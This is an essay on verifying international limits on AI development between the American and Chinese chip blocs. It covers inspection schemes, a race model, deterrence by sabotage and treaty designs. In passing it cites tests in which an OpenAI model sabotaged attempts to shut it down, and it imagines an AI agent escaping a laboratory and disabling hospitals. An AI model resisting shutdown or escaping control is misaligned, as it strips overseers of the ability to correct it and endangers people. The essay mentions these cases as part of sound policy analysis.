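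The two processors need a tamper-proof enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. The blocs would not swap guarantee processors this way, because a bloc could use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips. The approach also depends on members trusting their own bloc's designers. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes Pax Silica as a coalition built on economic exchange more than common values, and members of such a coalition may want to inspect the devices themselves.

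A bloc's leader can also police its members. The United States can already withhold chips from a country that tolerates smuggling, which is far more than an international inspectorate could do. China has less power over members of its own bloc that depend on American chips. The rival bloc would still have to believe that a leader would report violations by its own members. The Allies' treatment of Germany in the 1920s suggests that governments overlook violations when exposing them is inconvenient.

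Nuclear verification found a workable way to combine a bloc's own inspections with outside checks. Euratom, the European nuclear agency founded in 1957, used its own inspectors to check its members' civilian nuclear material. In the 1960s the Soviet Union objected that Western Europe would be inspecting itself. Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom kept its inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gained the right to check their findings independently. An AI bloc could likewise inspect its own members while outsiders checked a sample of its work.

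Access to chips could reward states for complying. Chatham House notes that many poorer countries care more about getting AI infrastructure than about regulating it, so they would have a lot to lose if they were cut off. In the first example from the simplified model of inspection, deterring a state from cheating required a 40% chance of detection. If a state caught cheating also lost chips worth 60, its total loss would rise from 90 to 150, and a 29% chance would be enough.

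Using chip access as leverage works on members that need the leader's chips, but much less well between the leaders. The United States can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell, and Congress may soon make them harder to offer as a reward. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. During that time the president would have little of value to offer in exchange for access to Chinese factories.

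A bloc can also test verification methods in friendly countries. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 processors. If the software failed to locate one in 1,000 each month, officials would have about 100 cases a month to investigate and would learn how many were broken machines. That would be very useful to anyone designing a treaty, but the Commerce Department may never collect the information. The March text of the Chip Security Act would require reports whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under an amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, the rule only "may include" such reports.

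Rehman also points out that the bill provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. If every operator knew the date of its inspection in advance, a trial would reveal little about how well inspections catch cheating.

A verification method that works between allies may not work between rivals. From 2007 Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, and together they built a detector that shows only a pass or a fail, which no treaty has used. Chinese officials would be more likely to accept a method that their own engineers had been free to try to break, so a trial inside the American bloc would be more useful if it included some Chinese engineers.

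### One chip supply or two

To compare the two situations, suppose the world's factories make 10 million H100-equivalents in a year. The error rates below are invented to illustrate what changes when the supply is divided.

In the first scenario, both countries buy from the same factories, and both have inspectors at the gates. If the inspectors miss one chip in 1,000, they lose track of 10,000 chips, enough for one site of about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. The United States and China would each know how many new chips the other received. China would need its own inspectors because the factories would be in places much friendlier to the United States than to China, and it would still have to trust chips that American companies designed.

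In the second world, the American bloc makes 9 million chips and China makes 1 million, and neither admits the other's inspectors. Suppose Washington can estimate Chinese output to within 20%, which would be a good result given that current estimates of China's total stock differ by more than a factor of two. The uncertainty is still 200,000 chips, which at 40% of their rated speed could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than the estimated compute used in the largest known training run. Even if Beijing can estimate the larger American output to within 5%, its uncertainty is 450,000 chips, more than twice Washington's.

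If both sides then opened their factories, and inspectors again missed one chip in 1,000, the total would fall back to 10,000.

| | One shared supply | Two supplies, factories closed | Two supplies, factories open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side can count | New chips going to both countries | Its own chips; it can only estimate the other's | New chips from both industries |
| New chips unaccounted for | 10,000 | 200,000 Chinese; 450,000 from the American bloc | 10,000 |
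| What each side takes on trust | The declared stock of older chips; for China, American chip designs too | The other's output, older stock and chip designs | The other's older stock and chip designs, and that it has no secret factory |
| Agreements that remain possible | Limits on total computing power and on very large training runs | Incident warnings, monitoring of named sites, and controls on access by terrorists | Much the same limits as with a shared supply |

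The two governments could monitor named sites in any of these worlds, because Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors. An agreement might cover the ten largest data centres in each country. It would be useful if the main worry was what happened at those sites, but neither side could treat it as a limit on the other's total effort.

A split in the chip supply therefore hinders verification most when inspectors can't enter the factories. If both industries opened their factories, counting their chips could in principle be almost as easy as counting those of a single industry. But inspectors can do much of the counting outside China when the supply is shared, whereas separate supplies would require Beijing to admit foreigners to one of its most sensitive industries. Chatham House thinks China can't accept outside access to model weights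 or training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own companies by treaty. China might find it easier to accept inspectors counting chips at the factory gate, since this would expose neither weights nor training methods, though it would reveal how well Chinese chipmaking was going.

Opening the factories to inspectors late would not reveal how many chips they had already made. If Washington underestimated Chinese output by 200,000 chips a year and inspectors arrived after three years, they could count every new chip from then on and still miss 600,000 made earlier.

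## What do rivals do when they cannot verify?

Without inspectors, each government has to guess how far its rival has got and how careful that rival is being. A government in this position may race. Strategists have proposed two alternatives: build a lead that the rival can't close, or threaten to wreck any project that gets too far. Both require the government to know fairly well what its rival is doing.

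### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by being less careful. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

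A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success, or s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

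s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the follower. The follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to overtake the leader, so it gains nothing by trying. If e rises to 1 and neither team's technology changes, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%.

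### When information makes things worse

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Cutting every corner adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, carelessness makes little difference to who wins. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
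|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters a lot (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters less (µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest here. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Public information can still be safer than private information when µ and e are both low, as in the second row.

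The information in the model is about what a rival could do, while verification of a binding limit is about what the rival is doing, so this result is not an argument against verification. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.6, suppose both teams accept complete safety and can check each other. The leader still wins, and its expected value rises from 0.5 to 1, while the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If they can't check, the follower could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.4. At e = 1, the follower gets nothing from a rival's victory, however safe, so it would need some other reward for signing.

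Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race and note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Their result supports monitoring that reports compliance and little else, because a report that also revealed a shrinking gap between the two sides could make the leader less careful.

In the model, more teams usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. With µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster is 45% with five teams and 23% with two. But if merging into two blocs also raised e to 1, the chance would be 42%, and nearly all of the benefit would be lost.

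### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all teams are equally hostile, that their capabilities are independent, and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a system more useful. Teams in the model also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot observe a rival and then respond.

The assumption that matters most for governments is probably that the race will end with one winner. Later work at RAND, an American research organization, questions this, arguing that a country or company that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead if it were better at withstanding and recovering from the damage AI causes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, as a serious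 danger in itself. They would invest in resilience instead.

In the model's terms, resilience lowers e, because losing does less harm. With Δ still at 0.3, cutting e from 0.6 to 0.3 would let the leader be completely safe. Nobody knows whether coming second would be that bearable, and a government will keep racing if it doubts this.

### A coalition of democracies

A larger lead also makes the leader safer. With e at 0.6, doubling the lead Δ from 0.3 to 0.6 would let the leader take every precaution and still win.

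Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to have a lead of this kind. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June 2026, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. It proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, which would make it a bloc in the full sense. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the plan because chip restrictions also hold back its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the plan wrong.

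Anthropic says that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. By September, however, Amodei wanted to use up some of that lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation.

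The agreement among companies is essential because Δ in the race model is the gap between the top two teams, regardless of country. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If those two are close in capability, even a huge lead over China won't make either of them careful. A coalition would have to restrain its own companies first, and it would use the embedded evaluators to verify their compliance.

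Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Alberto considers China so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its position. But in 2025 the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judged that the United States and China were probably only months apart.

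A leader that overestimates its lead could make matters worse. Suppose it believes Δ is 0.3 and chooses safety of 0.5, but the true gap is 0.2. With e at 0.6, the follower would rather win with safety just under 0.3 than let the leader win, so the leader's caution lets a less careful rival win. The lead strategy therefore also depends on getting good intelligence from a country the leader is trying to cut off.

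### The Chinese objection

Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance.

The complaint about barriers is accurate, since denying chips to adversaries is part of the plan. The complaint about exclusion is weaker, because Amodei wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments eventually. But by then the coalition would have secured its lead, and China might be agreeing to stay second. The coalition would also face the commitment problem, because it couldn't easily prove that it would never exploit its position.

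Denial could therefore raise enmity. If chip restrictions pushed e from 0.6 to 1, the leader would have to widen its lead from 0.3 to 0.5 to keep its safety at 0.5. Supporters and critics of the strategy probably disagree mainly about whether the restrictions affect Δ or e more, and nobody has a good measure of either. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what democracies should lead in, by how much, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

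### Would China cheat?

Some advocates of an American lead would not slow down at all. In the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. China is also behind, so slowing everyone else down would help it.

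The evidence cited is China's record on trade agreements, along with German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. These precedents are a good reason not to rely on an unverified promise, but they aren't direct evidence of what China intends to do under a hypothetical AI treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg reply in advance that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing email at noon. That is a strong objection to a ban on particular uses, but a compute threshold would apply whatever the model was for. They also say that processor hours can't be inspected, which goes too far if the host allows meters and logs. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section with these arguments, and that they edited it.)

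Advocates of denying China the inputs to AI cite estimates that the chokepoints will last five to ten years. But evasion is also hard to detect. They describe smuggling through Singapore and at least 11 Chinese entities that sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. American officials can do more about leaks in friendly countries than about a secret site in China, so denial is easier to enforce than a treaty, though it can still be evaded.

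Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as quickly as possible. A leader that does this gives up the safety that its lead could have made possible. They give accidents oddly little weight, given that they cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged attempts to shut it down. Kumari reports that Donald Trump has also rejected a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

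Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, combine the two approaches. They would extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and pay for research on verification meanwhile. They aren't sure slowing down would be worthwhile, but they want the option to exist. This seems more sensible than relying on the lead alone, because it leaves an alternative if China catches up.

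### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state tried to use an overwhelming lead in AI to dominate the world, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Knowing this, neither side should try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

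A state could carry out these threats in stages, beginning with covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The obvious trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. To limit the harm from an attack, countries would build data centres away from cities.

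Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They expect it to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development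 but never halted it.

The threat may also cost its target too little. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme gets sabotaged. It might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and sabotage works with probability q. Trying doesn't pay when

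(1 − q) × 100 ≤ 10

so sabotage has to work at least 90% of the time. If the rival also threatens damage worth 50 to other targets whenever its sabotage succeeds, 60% is enough. But it is then threatening something much closer to war, which is what MIRI expects the strategy to require.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expects attacks has to spend money on defences and may choose less alarming methods. If it continues anyway, others learn that it is dangerous and can justify stronger action. This is a fair defence of a more modest goal, but it describes a slower and more expensive race rather than the stable standoff that the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

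*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if cyberattacks on AI projects stopped working, only missiles would be left to sabotage them, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like escalation, and expect the cost of full protection to discourage it for now. But a state that wants to keep its lead has to stop rivals from stealing its models. Amodei calls for stronger protection against such theft, which would also keep out saboteurs.

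### Seeing a breakout in time

Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage requires monitoring, even though it doesn't require a treaty. A state has to detect a breakout early enough to stop it and be confident that it hasn't mistaken something else for one.

MIRI argues that full automation of AI research is too late a trigger because it would leave very little time to act. A state could also approach full automation in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Amodei believes that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so this gradual approach may already be happening without anyone intending it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If spies need six weeks to find and confirm a project, they would finish before a year-long recursion did,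 but not before a month-long one. A hidden data centre could add months to the search.

Rivals can also be wrong about what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. The opposite mistake is to watch chips and data centres closely and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors.

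False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose analysts assess 200 large projects, of which ten are real bids for superintelligence. They correctly flag nine of the ten and wrongly flag 19 (10%) of the other 190. Any given alarm then has only a 32% chance (9 in 28) of being right.

A frightened government might act on it anyway. Let W be the cost of attacking a harmless project, and L the cost of letting a real one succeed. If an attack would work, and p is the probability that the alarm is right, attacking has the lower expected cost when

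p > W / (W + L)

If the government thinks domination by its rival would be nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold is 10%. The government would then attack after each of the 28 alarms. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal, MAIM. They are right that the fear behind such attacks would exist without MAIM. Jervis described the same pressure in 1978, long before MAIM was proposed. But a government that has already prepared its cyberattacks can act on a false alarm much faster.

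The first steps on the ladder may not clear up misunderstandings either. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to communicate growing discomfort. But large training runs break down by accident every day, so engineers may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault. They may also blame an accidental failure on sabotage, which could lead to retaliation for an attack that never happened.

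Better monitoring would reduce all these dangers, so MAIM's supporters want inspections and other transparency measures. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept these measures. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would already need that transparency to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage can provide enough information at first, since security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. They may be right, but a spy who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal its methods too, and the laboratory's government will do its best to catch the spy.

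An earlier trigger would be easier to monitor. MIRI suggests basing the threat on chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which would delay some of AI's benefits. Outsiders can see a 100-megawatt data centre, but not whether the research inside it still involves people. But states would have to threaten to bomb facilities that mostly do harmless work, and that threat is harder to believe.

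Lowering the stakes would also help. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. If a government believed it could survive and recover from a rival's breakthrough, so that L was no larger than W, it would need to be at least 50% sure before attacking. If an alarm left it only 32% sure, it would keep investigating instead of attacking.

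## What would make a verified agreement possible?

Two rivals will prefer a verified agreement to racing or sabotage only if both expect to do better under it. Six conditions make that more likely:

1. Both sides fear the same danger.
2. Neither side is sure that a lead in AI would last.
3. Inspectors can detect serious cheating without learning too many secrets.
4. The other side has time to respond to a violation.
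5. Each government has enough support at home.
6. States outside the leading pair gain something by joining.

Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments care less about sovereignty and ease of verification when they are more afraid of AI.

### A danger that both sides fear

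If neither side wants an outcome, each gives up little by promising to avoid it and can easily believe the other's promise. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and the spread of nuclear weapons while they remained enemies. He thinks the closest equivalent in AI is the risk that a very capable system causes a catastrophe by accident or in the hands of terrorists.

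By late 2026 both governments had said they wanted to keep AI under human control. But Werbach notes that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks or persuading people to become spies, are also useful to a state. He doubts that either government will give these up. They therefore share a fear of accidents and terrorists much more than a fear of their own weapons. If each came to fear the other's AI more than losing control of its own, decoupling would look like the safer policy.

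### Doubt that a lead would last

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what their own place in it would be. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) applies the idea to technology races. A state that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to want rules that limit the race and protect the loser, but a state that is confident of winning doesn't. Harry Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, despite Robert Oppenheimer's arguments that it soon would. The superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

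Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which ought to leave plenty of doubt about who will win. But according to Werbach, the Biden administration believed the United States could lead the race but might never win it outright, whereas the Trump administration believes somebody will win. On that view, even a seven-month lead is worth protecting. Confidence can also encourage China to decouple, since it would have less to lose from a complete break if it were sure of its own chips.

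### Detection and time to respond

Experts can sometimes work out how to detect cheating before their governments reach an agreement. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. But AI training methods can change within a year, while the seismic signal from an underground explosion stays much the same for decades. Washington and Beijing have not announced any joint tests of AI monitoring equipment. If the only methods that worked required access to military sites or the models, both sides would probably keep inspectors out and rely on separation.

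Other states also have to detect a violation early enough to act. Emery-Xu and colleagues would ask of any proposal how long a violation takes to discover, how long a breakout takes, whether other states could disrupt it in time, and where each major power would stand if the agreement collapsed. Limits on battleships did well on these tests because the ships took years to build. A data centre that already has its chips can exceed a training limit within days.

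*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, acknowledges this problem. It says that if states dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but it would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

If one rival breaks the agreement, the other also needs a response it is willing to use. Daley suggests stricter inspections or suspending market access, but losing market access is a weak threat between countries that have already stopped trading the most important goods. A government that expects to learn of a breakout too late will want more chips for itself and fewer for its rival.

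### Support at home and abroad

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, after years of technical work. A president can make a political agreement without the Senate, but the next president can leave it just as easily. China's leaders don't face such a vote, though they would still need their army and security services to let foreign inspectors in.

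Finke cites surveys suggesting that the American and British public might support limits on AI. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Meanwhile, Congress has been working on tighter chip controls. It is much easier to win votes for denying chips to China than for admitting Chinese inspectors, and domestic firms that profit from a closed market will lobby to keep it closed.

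An agreement between two countries would also leave others free to keep developing AI. The proposed treaty's drafters estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. Benefits can persuade other states to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power, and since the early 1990s a fund under the ozone agreement has helped poorer countries replace the chemicals that destroy ozone. Every UN member has joined the ozone agreement, but good substitutes for the chemicals existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so such benefits may not persuade a state that thinks it needs the weapon.

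In late 2026, China's organization offers its members help with AI, and the American one offers its members a place in its supply chains. Neither requires members to accept inspections in return. If countries outside the blocs can get chips only by joining a bloc, their demand for AI will strengthen the blocs instead of an agreement.

### Does progress need a crisis?

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may be possible only once the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. A crisis forces quick decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, but they want governments to have draft treaties and agreed "red lines" ready for one, because attention soon fades afterwards.

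In their account, four things determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules: whether leaders present it as a collective problem, whether anyone has authority to act that others accept, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' incentives stay aligned afterwards.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident is a good example. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. The fallout crossed borders, nobody thought it was an attack, and the IAEA could host the talks. The financial crisis of 2008 also hit all the major economies at once, and their central banks and finance ministries already knew how to work together. They later agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

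In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared plan.

The response to COVID-19 is harder to explain this way. The disease harmed every major power, and the World Health Organization already existed, yet governments mostly acted separately. One difference from Chernobyl is that the United States and China blamed each other for the pandemic. In July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the organization.

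The attacks of 11 September 2001 had mixed effects. Wilkinson and colleagues credit them with changes in financial monitoring and security cooperation. But three months later, George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Finke quotes him as saying the treaty hindered defences against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Bush had wanted to leave before the attacks, so they probably made an existing plan easier to carry out.

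Rivals seem most likely to agree on rules after a crisis that harms both, that neither can plausibly blame on the other, and that an existing body can handle. A crisis is more likely to deepen rivalry when one side suspects an attack or expects to gain from the other's trouble. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and shut down hospitals in both countries, the two governments might cooperate, as rivals did after Chernobyl. If it shut down hospitals only in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect sabotage. Agreed ways to trace an incident would therefore be most useful if they were in place before it happened.

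Modest agreements don't always need a crisis. The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and their first missile limits in 1972 without a disaster just beforehand. The US-China incident channel followed several alarming events in AI, but nothing on the scale of Chernobyl. The 1986 conventions that followed Chernobyl required states to report accidents but didn't limit reactors or send inspectors to them, so there is less support than there seems to be for the claim that intrusive inspection needs a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also selected only a handful of cases, so their work can't show how often a crisis produces no rules.

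### Would great powers give up a potent weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They test this on three treaties that look like exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that were risky to use and that nuclear weapons could replace. British analysts thought biological weapons would add a negligible deterrent next to a hydrogen bomb.
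- The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where few people thought they would be effective. It restricted deployment but not development.
- The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States left once the technology began to look workable.

Other arms agreements also left the parties with substitutes. After the naval powers limited battleships in 1922, they competed in cruisers. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground testing, and the INF Treaty still allowed long-range missiles and missiles on ships and aircraft. START I is the hardest case to explain this way because nothing could replace nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that once each side could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little, so the superpowers could give up surplus warheads while keeping nuclear weapons.

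The argument holds up, but it would be hard to disprove even if it were wrong. Whenever a great power gives up a weapon, someone can say afterwards that the weapon wasn't very potent or that it had a substitute. Very few weapons have lacked a substitute, and nuclear weapons may be the only clear example. The pattern is therefore a good reason for caution, but weak evidence that an AI agreement is impossible.

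Whether leaders would sign a verified agreement on AI depends on what they think they would be giving up. Supporters of a halt believe that nobody could control superintelligence, which would make it useless as a weapon. A president who agreed with them would lose very little by signing. But a president who expected to control it would see signing as giving up the most powerful weapon ever made, and history suggests that such a president would refuse.

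### Four designs

| Design | What it limits | What inspectors must check | Who must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal warning | Secrecy about large training runs | That nobody makes a large run without declaring it | The United States and China, with help from states that host their chips |
| Verified safety rules | How developers train, test and use powerful models | That developers follow the rules, and do no large-scale work elsewhere | Every state with frontier developers |
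| Halt to frontier development | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Nearly all AI chips and what they are doing, plus research | Almost every state |
| Non-proliferation | The spread of advanced AI beyond a few powers | Transfers of chips and models, and large data centres outside the club | The leading powers and chip suppliers, and preferably the excluded states |

Reciprocal warning, the agreement in Daley's feedback-loop example, requires the least restraint. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if they didn't match. Governments would join if they thought that being surprised and having to mobilize in a hurry would be worse for them than giving up secrecy. The weakness is that a government warned of a large training run may respond by starting a larger one.

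Safety rules would do more to prevent accidents, if the two sides could agree on what counts as safe. Werbach suggests cooperating on methods for evaluating AI systems, which officials in both countries already work on. The guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie discuss could enforce agreed rules. If the parties didn't update a set of rules, it would expire and the chips would revert to a baseline set. Expiry keeps the rules from becoming outdated, but it also lets any party with a veto hold up the next version.

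The 2025 draft treaty goes furthest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level but only 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold. The chip limit would therefore be much better at preventing banned runs than at preventing smaller runs that evade monitoring.

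The United States and China would run the draft treaty's executive council at first. Specialized uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, would remain legal. The treaty would also ban research that makes verification harder. Scher's example is methods for training on scattered chips. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters believe, a halt addresses the danger most directly. But the drafters accept that a halt would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

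Non-proliferation has the strongest precedent because it lets the leading powers keep what they have. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small club of states that would have norms for its own use of AI and share the benefits with everyone else. Excluded countries could use models over the internet, but the models would stay in the club's data centres. Tracking goods between states is less intrusive than inspecting activity within them, and cheating matters less because the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

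However, non-proliferation would do little about a race between the club's own members. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would be enough only if the incentive to take dangerous risks fell as AI improved. A club led by the United States alone would also just be a bloc. For China to help lead it, the United States would have to reverse the policy behind its chip controls, which treat China as one of the states to exclude.

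### Leaving an agreement

Finke distinguishes between conditions for relaxing an agreement, for example by raising its compute limit, and conditions for ending it. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he examined set criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose, and most covered only early withdrawal by a party.

A good condition for ending the agreement would depend on whether AI had become safe enough, and everyone could tell when it had been met, but these aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies might prepare to race as it approached. If the agreement ended after several years without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it in force could cause an accident. Governments could ask a panel of experts to decide whether AI was safe enough, but might not accept its answer.

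Finke therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties still couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on the danger that an outsider gets enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

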